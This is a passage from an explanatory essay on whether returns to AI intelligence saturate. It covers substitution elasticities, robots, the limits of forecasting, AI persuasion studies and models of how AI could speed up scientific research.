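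Kording and Marinescu also set the weight on physical work at 0.2 rather than 0.5, which raises the ceiling on output from 2.8 to 11 if both inputs start at 1. The ceiling falls from 32 to 5 as the weight rises from 0.1 to 0.35, the range they try. With all their baseline settings, output is about 5.8 times as high when AI does every intelligence task as when it does none, and unlimited AI would multiply that by another 3.2. Returns to intelligence can therefore "saturate" in this model after output has grown 18-fold, so saturation does not imply that AI will change little. The 18-fold figure isn't a forecast, because they chose some of the settings for illustration.

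Their conclusions about wages are less robust. In the baseline, where the amount of AI is fixed, wages rise and then fall as AI takes over more intelligence tasks. They rise because plentiful intelligence makes physical workers more productive, then fall because displaced workers crowd into physical jobs, where equipment is limited. But Kording and Marinescu chose the weight of 0.2 to illustrate this pattern, and at 0.35 wages never fall. If the amount of AI doubles every six months, wages also rise and then level off without falling.

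A higher elasticity is better for output and worse for wages while AI is taking over, because virtual services can then replace the physical jobs that displaced workers move into. Kording and Marinescu suggest watching the share of people employed in intelligence work. In their model, automation can reduce wages only if that share falls.

They also cite evidence that returns to human intelligence flatten. In one study, for example, higher pay among the top 3% of earners was associated with slightly lower cognitive ability. This is weak evidence about AI, because pay at the top depends on many things besides ability and the study covers only the range of human intelligence.

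### Weak links in economic growth

Growth economists find the same limit by analyzing tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), which builds on a 2019 paper by Charles Jones of Stanford, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, treats production as a set of tasks that machines gradually take over. Bottlenecks can restrain growth as long as people must do some of the tasks, but growth can explode if AI does all the work of producing both goods and new ideas.

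Jones calls the remaining tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives the example that computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) explains the related "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

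Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that earn a share s of GDP, the economy's total output:

GDP afterwards / GDP before = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This is the earlier ceiling with w replaced by 1 − s. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinite software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5. Cognitive work earns about a third of GDP if it makes up half of all labour. Making that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by 19% if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, or by 50% if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0.75, GDP would more than triple.

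The 19% figure assumes that the output of all other tasks stays fixed, as if the people who used to do cognitive work did no other work. If they moved into the remaining jobs and doubled the labour available there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. Retraining takes years, and not every accountant would make a good electrician, so the actual gain is probably between 19% and 48%.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 because a survey of many estimates for capital and labour argues for that value as the average. Newer estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat all of these estimates as upper limits for σ, because firms can also respond to cheaper machines by giving them new tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to swap than the tasks are.

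Computers provide better evidence. If σ is below 1, an input that becomes plentiful should earn a smaller share of income, as in the example of developers' earnings. Computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power had grown enormously. These figures come from a 2024 release, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI.

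History also suggests that machines add the most value when they spread to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if no new tasks had been automated after 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth, meaning growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. They had no records of which tasks machines did each year, so they asked ChatGPT to estimate this, a step they call heroic. The exact percentage is therefore unreliable.

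Weak links slow growth in their simulations but don't necessarily stop it. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and then explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. Much of this disagreement is about when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks, which can't be determined from an elasticity.

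### Robots could make physical work grow too

The ceiling exists because physical work stays fixed while intelligence grows. If both inputs double, output doubles, whatever the elasticity. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that AI able to do every remote job could also run robots, because some remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. A $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour.

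Binder then used the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it could, physical output would double about once a year. If it reinvested half, output would double every 20 months. Growth would be slower at first because there are few autonomous robots today, and electricity generation would take about four years to double.

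Kording and Marinescu doubt that robots can spread this fast. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline is slowing. That is a fivefold fall in 30 years, while the price of a fixed level of AI performance fell 13-fold in one year. But Binder's argument doesn't need robots to get much cheaper. They are already cheap enough at $30,000, and better AI could supply the good control they lack.

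Kording and Marinescu also reply more generally that if robots take over some physical work, we can redraw the line between machine tasks and human tasks, and the formula still applies. The ceiling rises but doesn't disappear until machines can do everything.

The share of tasks left to humans then matters a great deal. Suppose people do 20 equally important tasks and AI becomes infinitely productive at 19 of them. If nobody changes jobs, output rises only 3.6-fold when σ is 0.3. Binder points out that if everyone moved to the last task, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, even if the tasks must be combined in fixed proportions. Binder expects that someone will have automated the last task by then.

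Robots are the best answer to the claim that returns to intelligence must level off, but this answer is still mostly hypothetical. Binder's tables show how fast an automated economy could grow, but not when AI will be able to run one, and Binder says today's systems are not close to doing all the work humans can. The calculation also measures physical output rather than value, and doubling the output of machine tools every year does not by itself double what people would pay for.

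### Substitution over decades

Users may also find it easier to replace a scarce input when they have more time. A hospital can't replace its nurses with software this year, but in 20 years somebody may have designed treatments that need less nursing. This is Amodei's "routing around" in economic terms. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a similar objection to Jones and Tonetti's model, in which new ideas improve every kind of task at once. He argues that real firms have strong reasons to aim their research at whichever task is holding them up.

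*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI can improve. It can become more efficient, so that the same computing power does more of the work AI already does, or more capable, so that fewer tasks require people. The tasks that only people can do limit how much efficiency can add to output, and greater capability raises that limit. Additional, cheaper copies of a standard model could therefore be worth almost nothing while a more capable model was still worth a great deal.

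Time alone may not raise the elasticity above 1. It hasn't for computers, whose share of income has fallen for 25 years. But for most of that period computers could do only what programmers had spelled out, and AI can attempt a much wider range of work.

Direct evidence is scarce even for AI research, where people have looked for it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion? (2025)* estimates how easily researchers' thinking can replace computing power. In the baseline version, the two are strong substitutes. In a version that allows for the growing size of leading experiments, the elasticity of substitution is close to zero, meaning thinking can barely replace computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* assumes an elasticity of 1 between cognitive and physical inputs to research, with a weight of 0.7 on the cognitive side. Ten times as much thinking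 then gives about five times the research effort, with no ceiling. These elasticities lead to very different forecasts, and the data don't yet strongly favour any of them.

### New goods that need less physical work

People can also buy different things. If restaurant meals stay expensive while games become excellent and nearly free, some households will spend more evenings playing games. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out this shift because its list of tasks is fixed, and inventions only provide new ways of doing those tasks. They report that many of the predictions stayed the same when they tried adding new products, but they left that version for future work.

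The pandemic gives some idea of how far in-person activity can move online. Kording and Marinescu note that 60% of workers could work remotely at its height, so a great deal of activity didn't require people to be in the same room. They also note that American school districts that taught online had significantly worse results, so online teaching was possible but a poor replacement for the classroom.

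New goods remove the limit on the value AI can produce only if people keep accepting them in place of food, housing and care. AI can't create land, and a household with unlimited entertainment still needs somewhere to live. How readily people substitute one good for another (the elasticity of substitution) depends on their tastes, which may be harder to change than production methods.

### What productivity figures can tell us

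So far, AI's effect on the productivity of whole economies looks small. Kording and Marinescu cite a Danish study in which workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time. In an American survey from late 2024, users reported saving 5.4%, or 1.4% averaged over all workers. Conversable Economist wrote in August 2026 that average income in the United States had grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and that no technology, including electrification, antibiotics and the internet, had lifted growth above that average for long.

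These figures count slightly against the more explosive forecasts, but they are weak evidence about returns to intelligence. The two studies of workers mostly measured chatbots much less capable than the models of late 2026, and workers who save time don't necessarily produce more. A 150-year average would hardly move even if growth had picked up last year. GDP also misses much of the value of better health, which could be AI's largest benefit, according to Conversable Economist.

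Even with perfect figures, economists couldn't yet measure the elasticity, σ. Suppose the work AI can do earns 2% of national income, as software does, and the amount of that work grows tenfold over ten years. Output ends up 1.8% higher if σ is 0.5 and 6% higher if σ is 1.25. That difference is about 0.4 percentage points of growth a year, which an ordinary recession or an oil shock could easily hide. After a millionfold increase, output would be 2% higher if σ is 0.5 and 3.7 times as high if σ is 1.25.

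## Problems where a smarter system does no better

Scarce inputs can limit what intelligence is worth even if its answers keep getting better. Some problems also have a best possible answer, and people may already be close to it on some of them. Where they are, a more capable model would add very little, however much land, labour or equipment its owner had.

François Chollet's version of this claim relies on his 2019 proposal, explained in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*, to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns skills on unfamiliar tasks. This efficiency has an upper bound, because a learner can't extract more information from ten examples than they contain. In posts from March 2026, quoted on Noahpinion, Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and said smart people aren't quite at that bound yet. Machines are faster and remember more, but Chollet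 thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools.

A limit on Chollet's ratio doesn't limit how much value a system can produce. Language models score badly on it because they learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Yet an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical claim that had been open for 87 years.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI far surpasses people at chess, but think few real-world tasks resemble chess in this way. Chance affects the outcome of many tasks, which leaves a high irreducible error, the error that remains however good the predictor is. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting political events such as elections. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests, in a passage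 that a reader quotes on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil.

Clifford Sosin, an investor, thinks the supply of facts limits what AI can do. In his view, reasoning fills the gaps between known facts but produces no new ones. According to Sébastien's *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*, Sosin expects AI to advance fast in law, programming and mathematics, where consistent rules lead from problem to answer. In biology, materials and economics, somebody still has to run the experiment. But reasoning also helps to choose the experiment. A chemist who finds a working alloy in 5 trials instead of 20 gains about as much as one whose trials run four times as fast.

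### Error that no forecaster can remove

Suppose the best possible use of all the available evidence gives a party a 70% chance of winning an election. A common way to score a forecast is to count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, then square the gap between the forecast and the result. If q is the best possible probability and f is the forecast, the average error is

(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term. A forecast of 50% gives an average error of 0.25, and a forecast of 60% gives 0.22. A perfect forecast of 70% gives 0.21, the lowest average error any forecaster can achieve. Moving from 50% to 60% therefore makes three quarters of the possible improvement.

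New evidence can lower that limit. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared prices ten days apart on 3,175 questions from forecasting platforms, where a price is in effect the crowd's estimate of a probability. The average squared error fell from 0.084 to 0.077, a 9% reduction that came from news rather than greater intelligence.

Nobody knows q for a real election, so we can't directly see how close the best forecasters are to the limit. If an AI clearly beats them using the same evidence, they weren't very close. If it only ties with them, both may be at the limit, or the AI may still be improving and have only just reached human level.

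### Why better measurements add so few days

In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows until the forecast is useless. The usual example is the weather. If the initial error is e₀ and it doubles every d days, then after t days

error = e₀ · 2^(t/d)

If a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches E, the forecast horizon is

horizon = d · log₂(E / e₀)

A tenfold improvement in precision divides e₀ by 10, which extends the useful forecast by d · log₂(10), or about 3.3 · d days, whatever the initial precision. The table assumes that errors double every two days and that a temperature forecast is useless once it is wrong by 10 °C.

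| Error in today's temperatures | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.1 °C | 13.3 days |
| 0.01 °C | 19.9 days |
| 0.001 °C | 26.6 days |
| 0.0001 °C | 33.2 days |

Each tenfold gain in the precision of atmospheric measurements extends the range of a weather forecast by about 6.6 days, so a thousandfold gain adds only about 20. A smarter forecaster can combine the measurements better and use a more accurate model of the atmosphere, but after that only better instruments help.

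These returns diminish but have no ceiling. In 1969, however, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested that errors grow faster at small scales than at large ones, in which case each gain in precision adds less time than the one before. If every tenfold gain in the table added half as many days as the previous one, starting with 6.6, all future gains together would add only 13.3 days, and even perfect instruments could not extend the forecast past 26.6 days.

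Meteorologists have long put the real limit on weather forecasting at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenges this with forecasts of past weather that had some skill for at least 33 days. The researchers used an AI weather model to find starting conditions that led to the weather that actually occurred, which a real forecaster can't do because the outcome isn't known yet. The same starting conditions improved a second AI model's forecasts by less, so part of the gain probably came from cancelling out the first model's faults. The rest of the gain suggests that much better measurements could extend forecasts well past two weeks.

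Some long-range forecasting failures come from the models rather than from chaos. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine leading AI weather models for a simulated year. Some became unstable, drifted or stopped reproducing the seasons.

A limit on answering one question may also not apply to a similar one. Nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular Tuesday next month, but a farmer may only need to know whether the month will be dry. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather and ignore fine detail. Its forecasts were about as good as those of the leading physics-based system, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

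### AI has caught up with the best forecasters

The closest test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is a regular contest on Metaculus, a forecasting website, between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Contest | Bot team's score against professionals |
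|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap on the summer questions (May to August) is far too small to show that either team was better (p = 0.935). The professionals did slightly better as individuals, since four of the ten beat every bot. The bots' rapid climb to human level, with hardly any movement afterwards, is consistent with a ceiling, but two scores near zero are not enough to show that progress has stopped. The bots may pass the professionals next year.

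AI did better in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. AI systems finished first, second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

Taken alone, the win is only slight evidence against a ceiling near human level. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that each cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal. In the spring cup, people took the top two places and an AI came third.

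The evidence is somewhat stronger on questions that depend mostly on data. The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), partly on questions generated from economic, financial and other statistics. In July, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on these questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI. It concludes that the overall results are more consistent with a tie than with a win for AI.

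ForecastBench also shows forecasters the current market price on half of its questions. Dominus tested 527 forecasters and, after correcting for the number of tests, found none demonstrably more accurate than the price. This could mean that market prices are near the limit of possible accuracy, but superforecasters had an error of 0.083 on the 57 of their questions that had been settled, against 0.100 for the market. If that lead is real, forecasters could still improve on the price.

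Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting still holds, but only barely. AI still seems to be behind on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts said they expected AI to improve gradually on these questions.

Ordinary forecasters are not close to the limit of what can be predicted. A 2015 study led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times. AI that only matched superforecasters would therefore still be a big improvement for most organisations.

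### AI persuades better because it writes more

AI is now clearly more persuasive than the best people anyone has tested. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, covers 18,978 text conversations across four experiments. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again.

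Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI raised it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

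So even champion debaters were well below the limit of how persuasive someone can be in a text chat. But the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write human-length messages at human speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

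Chollet's account fits this result quite well, because the slowed-down AI was no better at persuading than a coached champion, and the full-speed AI won by delivering more information in the same time. His claim that people can match such advantages with tools fits less well, because about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI didn't significantly improve the debaters' results.

If an AI fundraiser's advantage comes from writing a lot of relevant facts quickly, a standard model might raise nearly as much money as a frontier one. A charity may care about the model's price, but it won't care whether the model succeeds through wit or speed.

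The study doesn't quite test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. Donating costs money, but many people are glad to have given, so it isn't clearly against their interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, expected evidence to falsify both predictions. Strictly speaking, that hasn't happened yet, but the persuasion result makes Narayanan and Kapoor's general view of human performance much harder to defend.

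### Smith's case for large gains without greater intelligence

Noah Smith writes that when the mathematician Terence Tao recommends a film, Tao sounds like any fairly smart person, and that perhaps nobody can do much better at such things. But in his July 2026 post on Noahpinion, Smith argues that AI could raise productivity enormously even if no single system ever became much smarter than a person.

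Even where a smarter system would do no better, AI could still add value because companies can copy it, while the number of human minds depends on birth rates. For example, superforecasters can charge over $10,000 for a forecast and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes, according to Hindustan Times. Many decisions are worth a few dollars of advice but not $10,000. However, adding forecasters doesn't necessarily make each forecast better. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, while the best ten nearly tied.

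Smith also expects AI to gather know-how that is scattered across a workforce. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that one enlarged to the size of Germany would have no bump taller than a millimetre. Nobody at Zeiss could write down the whole method, because each employee knows different tricks and may not notice using them. Smith suggests that American rare-earth refiners, who are decades behind Chinese competitors, could record their workers with smart glasses and sensors and let AI propose small improvements. The refiners would still have to try each change in a real plant. Smith concedes that companies may invent less if rivals can catch up more easily.

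Smith's most speculative suggestion is that AI may exploit regularities too complex for people to state, which he calls "cloud laws". Researchers looked for simple laws of language for decades with little success, but language models write fluently, though no one can say how. If economies or turbulent air have similar regularities, AI could predict or control things that no group of scientists could, because it doesn't have to simplify a pattern the way people do to explain it to one another. If so, Smith says, Chollet would be wrong that groups of people with ordinary tools can come close to AI in science.

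These arguments have different consequences for the price of frontier models. Copying AI and gathering know-how depend mostly on speed and scale, as Smith says, so many customers could get those benefits from standard models. Cloud laws could justify a more expensive model if it finds patterns that cheaper ones miss. Language is the best example so far, and better models kept finding more of its patterns. Nobody knows how many other subjects are like language, or how many are as chaotic as next month's weather.

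## Why scientific research could keep paying

A scientific discovery can help everyone at the same time, while an answer to a support ticket helps one customer once. One person's use of a discovery doesn't leave less of it for others. It also doesn't wear out, although a better discovery may replace it. If a new catalyst saved 100 million households $10 a year each, the total saving would be $1 billion a year. At an interest rate of 5%, that saving would be worth $20 billion today if it were permanent. Chemists might also use the catalyst to make further discoveries.

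This is the main reason to expect returns to intelligence to hold up in science even if they flatten in office work. Forecasts of AI's economic effect differ enormously depending on whether they include faster research. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) compares the work of two economists. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add at most 0.9% to GDP over ten years, excluding any revolution in how scientists work. Charles Jones has considered a thought experiment, rather than a prediction, in which AI speeds up innovation enough for the economy to grow by 10% a year.

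### Ideas are getting harder to find

Past discoveries help researchers make new ones, but researchers also tend to make the easiest discoveries first. Growth economists put both effects into one equation:

growth rate of A = θ · S · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is research effort, θ is a constant, and β describes how quickly further progress gets harder. With a fixed number of researchers, technology's growth rate stays constant if β is 0 and keeps falling if β is above 0.

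The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how research productivity has changed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The computer chip industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s to keep doubling chip density about every two years. Across the American economy, the growth that a given research effort produced halved about every 13 years.

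If growth stays steady, β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology grows. For chips, productivity fell by about 7% a year while density grew by 35% a year, so β is about 0.2. Bloom and his co-authors estimate β at 3.1 for the whole economy.

Agrawal and colleagues call this a demanding measure of productivity, because it counts percentage growth. If chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, each researcher was adding over 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip at the end as at the start. In that sense, ideas were getting easier to find. But percentages are probably the better guide to value, because a thousand extra transistors could transform a chip in 1971 but would make no noticeable difference today.

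### What ten times the research effort would achieve

After a one-time rise in effort, technology grows faster until the greater difficulty of new discoveries cancels out the extra effort. The equation then implies that

A is proportional to S^(1/β)

With β at 3.1, ten times the effort multiplies technology by 10^(1/3.1), or about 2.1. The table shows how long this takes if effort grows by 5.6% a year both before and after the jump. That is the rate needed to keep technology growing by 1.8% a year.

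| Years after the tenfold rise | Yearly growth of technology | Level of technology compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 1.0 times |
| 5 | 5.6% | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 3.7% | 1.7 times |
| 20 | 2.6% | 1.9 times |
| Long run | 1.8% | 2.1 times |

Doubling technology would roughly double income per person, an enormous but finite gain. Doubling it again would take another nearly ninefold increase in research effort. A single improvement in AI researchers therefore eventually stops producing further gains, and continued gains require research effort to keep growing faster than it used to.

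AI might supply that growth. In an earlier scenario, computing power grew about 1.4-fold a year even after spending on it slowed down. If research effort grew at that rate, technology would eventually grow by about 11% a year. But this assumes that computing power can replace everything in research, including laboratory work, which it currently can't.

The return on extra research effort also varies by field. With β at 0.2, ten times the effort would eventually make chips 100,000 times as dense, if physics allowed it. A single estimate for the whole economy averages fields like chip-making with fields where extra effort hardly helps.

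Noah Smith argues in *A golden age of science is coming* (Noahpinion) that the supply of able people used to limit research and that AI agents remove this limit. Countries that train more scientists eventually have to recruit less talented ones. Smith cites Ekerdt and Wu, who estimate that the expansion of American research lowered researchers' average ability by 37–53%. If research productivity halves every 13 years, this drop in ability accounts for roughly nine to 14 years of the decline. Copies of an AI model don't get worse as their number grows, so β may be a little lower for AI research than for human research, but most of the decline would remain.

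### Research as a search through combinations

Agrawal and colleagues describe research as a search in four stages. A team looking for a drug first needs a question, such as how to block a faulty protein. It then needs an idea for the kind of molecule that might work, a specific molecule to try, and a test of whether that molecule binds to the protein. In their model,

discoveries per scientist = Q · I · D · T

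Q is the chance that the team comes up with a question in a given period, I is the chance that it finds a promising idea, D is the chance that a proposed design passes its test, and T is the number of tests a scientist can run in the period.

New ideas are combinations of old ones. A stock of n ideas has 2^n − 1 possible combinations, so 100 ideas give about 10^30, far more than anyone could examine. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the number a team can usefully search grows only in proportion to n, from about 69 for 100 ideas to about 139 for 200.

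This assumption prevents explosive growth. Suppose instead that for every 1% rise in the number of possible combinations, a team could search about 0.1% more. Going from 100 ideas to 200 would then expand the search from about 10,000 combinations to about 10 million. If AI made that possible, each discovery would make the next much easier. Agrawal and colleagues deliberately rule out such explosions, noting that they are trivially easy to produce in models of this kind. Even without an explosion, they would call a rise in economic growth from 2% to 4% a year transformational.

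AI has helped most with the design stage. If a model raises the chance that a proposed molecule works from one in 1,000 to one in 100, a team needs 100 tests on average, instead of 1,000, to find one that works. But a team that already has more questions and ideas than it can pursue gains almost nothing from more of them, because the chances Q and I can't go above 100%.

The gains also differ by field. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, lists three things that make a scientific problem suitable for AI:

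- a set of possible answers too large to search exhaustively
- a clear measure of success
- plenty of data, real or simulated.

Much of biology meets all three conditions. Theoretical physics often has little data and no agreed way to score how promising a new concept is, so Agrawal and colleagues expect slower progress there. In materials science, AI can propose compounds quickly, but somebody still has to make them. Testing is much faster in machine-learning research, where experiments are computer programs that researchers can run thousands of times a day. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) supports the emphasis on data, finding the clearest breakthroughs in fields that already had good data infrastructure.

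Agrawal and colleagues also assume that human judgement remains indispensable, particularly where data are scarce. They expected a mathematician to remain the "primary architect" of a proof, which already looks dated now that AI has settled long-open problems. More convincingly, they show that a better AI model raises scientific output more when more scientists know how to use one, so a university that doesn't train its scientists to use AI may see little benefit from a frontier model.

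In the four-stage model, Agrawal and colleagues assume that a team always has enough scientists to run every test its ideas call for. Untested ideas can pile up when a team has too few scientists, an important problem that the model leaves out.

### A growing queue of untested hypotheses

Untested hypotheses pile up in real laboratories. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

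*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, by Hall, reports that about 44% of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said their main bottleneck had shifted in the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Hall notes that Codreanu and colleagues recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. That could make the time savings look larger than they are for the average scientist.

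Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week lets a scientist do the work of about 1.2 scientists. If all research effort rose by the same proportion, technology would eventually be only about 6% higher, using the economy-wide estimate of β.

Nearly half of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output, Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Losing a quarter of the seven hours would cut the 6% gain to under 5%. In physical fields, checking often means running an experiment. A mathematician can compare a proof with formal rules, but a biologist has to make a predicted protein and see what it does in a living system.

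As untested hypotheses accumulate, adding more becomes less useful and choosing among them becomes more valuable. Suppose a laboratory can run ten tests a year at $50,000 each, and one hypothesis in ten is right. It makes one discovery a year, for $500,000. Doubling the number of untested hypotheses doesn't change that. But if a better model picks hypotheses that are right one time in five, the laboratory makes two discoveries a year at $250,000 each. Even if a discovery is worth only the original $500,000, each extra percentage point of success is worth $5,000 per test, almost 200 times the $26.54 that Claude Fable 5.2 costs for an average benchmark task.

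Nobody yet knows how well AI chooses hypotheses. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of those in the backlog, but suspected that many were plausible enough to be worth testing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders is how to validate AI-generated ideas.

Scientists also use AI mostly for work that doesn't involve experiments. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. For the average scientist, reading and writing made up more than half of the messages about scientific work. In a survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but people who sign up for such a plan are likely to be optimistic about AI.

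Faster work may not lead to better questions, either. About half of the scientists in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, although most also reported broader and more ambitious research agendas. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a *Nature* study of 41 million papers, which found that scientists who adopt AI publish three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics scientists study shrinks by almost 5%.

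The scientists who adopted AI may have been more productive to begin with. If the narrowing is real, though, it reduces the benefit to society, which matters most here. Society may gain more from the first paper about an obscure protein than from the tenth about a popular one, even if a scientist can build a career on the latter.

### The social return to research

The social return is the value of an innovation to everyone, including what its maker does not collect. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimated it for the whole economy in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020). They asked what a country would lose by pausing research for a year. It would save what it spends on research, but its income would be lower in every later year because it would have missed a year of growth. If g is the yearly growth of income per person, r the interest rate and s the share of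 GDP that goes to research, then

benefit per dollar = (g / r) / s

With growth (g) at 1.8%, the discount rate (r) at 5% and research spending (s) at 2.7% of GDP, the lost income is worth 36% of a year's GDP, and each dollar of research returns about $13. Jones and Summers found it hard to get the return below $4, even with very cautious assumptions. Including better health or benefits to other countries could raise it above $20.

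Their baseline credits research with all growth in income per person, which is surely too generous. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025), credits it with much less. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that privately funded research and development (R&D) added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett add about the same for public research, using work by Fieldhouse and Mertens. Using the total of 0.4 points in the formula instead of 1.8 lowers the return to about $3 per dollar.

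The calculation also gives an average return, and extra research may be worth less. If an extra discovery this year uses up an easy idea that somebody would have found later, it puts technology ahead of its old path only temporarily. In the growth equation, the lead shrinks by about 5.6% a year, the rate at which research effort was growing in the table above. Adding that to the 5% interest rate lowers the return from $13 to about $6. Making both corrections lowers it to about $1.40.

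Even at $1.40, society gets back more than it spends. But innovators collect only about 2% of the benefit, by Nordhaus's estimate, so an AI developer can't infer from a high social return how much a laboratory would pay for a better model.

### Would automating ordinary work be worth more?

Erdil and Barnett agree that an AI system able to do all research, and used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth, but they deny that research would be its most valuable use. They credit research with 0.4 percentage points of growth, only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. Additional capital, such as machines and buildings, accounts for about half. The rest comes from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. Spending on capital is also higher, at about $5 trillion a year compared with $1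 trillion for private R&D.

They then compare a 1% rise in labour, which raises output by about 0.6%, with a 1% rise in research effort, which they think raises it about a fifth as much, or 0.12%. Even if research caused all productivity growth, as Bloom and his co-authors assume, the effect of research would be only about 0.3%. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so there is much more ordinary work to automate.

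These figures are a strong argument about total value, but the comparison changes when the supply of AI workers is limited. Ordinary labour costs 20 times as much in total as research labour, so increasing it by 1% takes 20 times as many additional workers. The number of AI workers that would increase research labour by 1% would therefore add only 0.6 / 20 = 0.03 in ordinary work, against 0.12 to 0.3 in research. On these figures, the first AI workers would add four to ten times as much output in research as in ordinary work. That ratio is somewhat too high, since research also needs equipment and its benefits take years to arrive.

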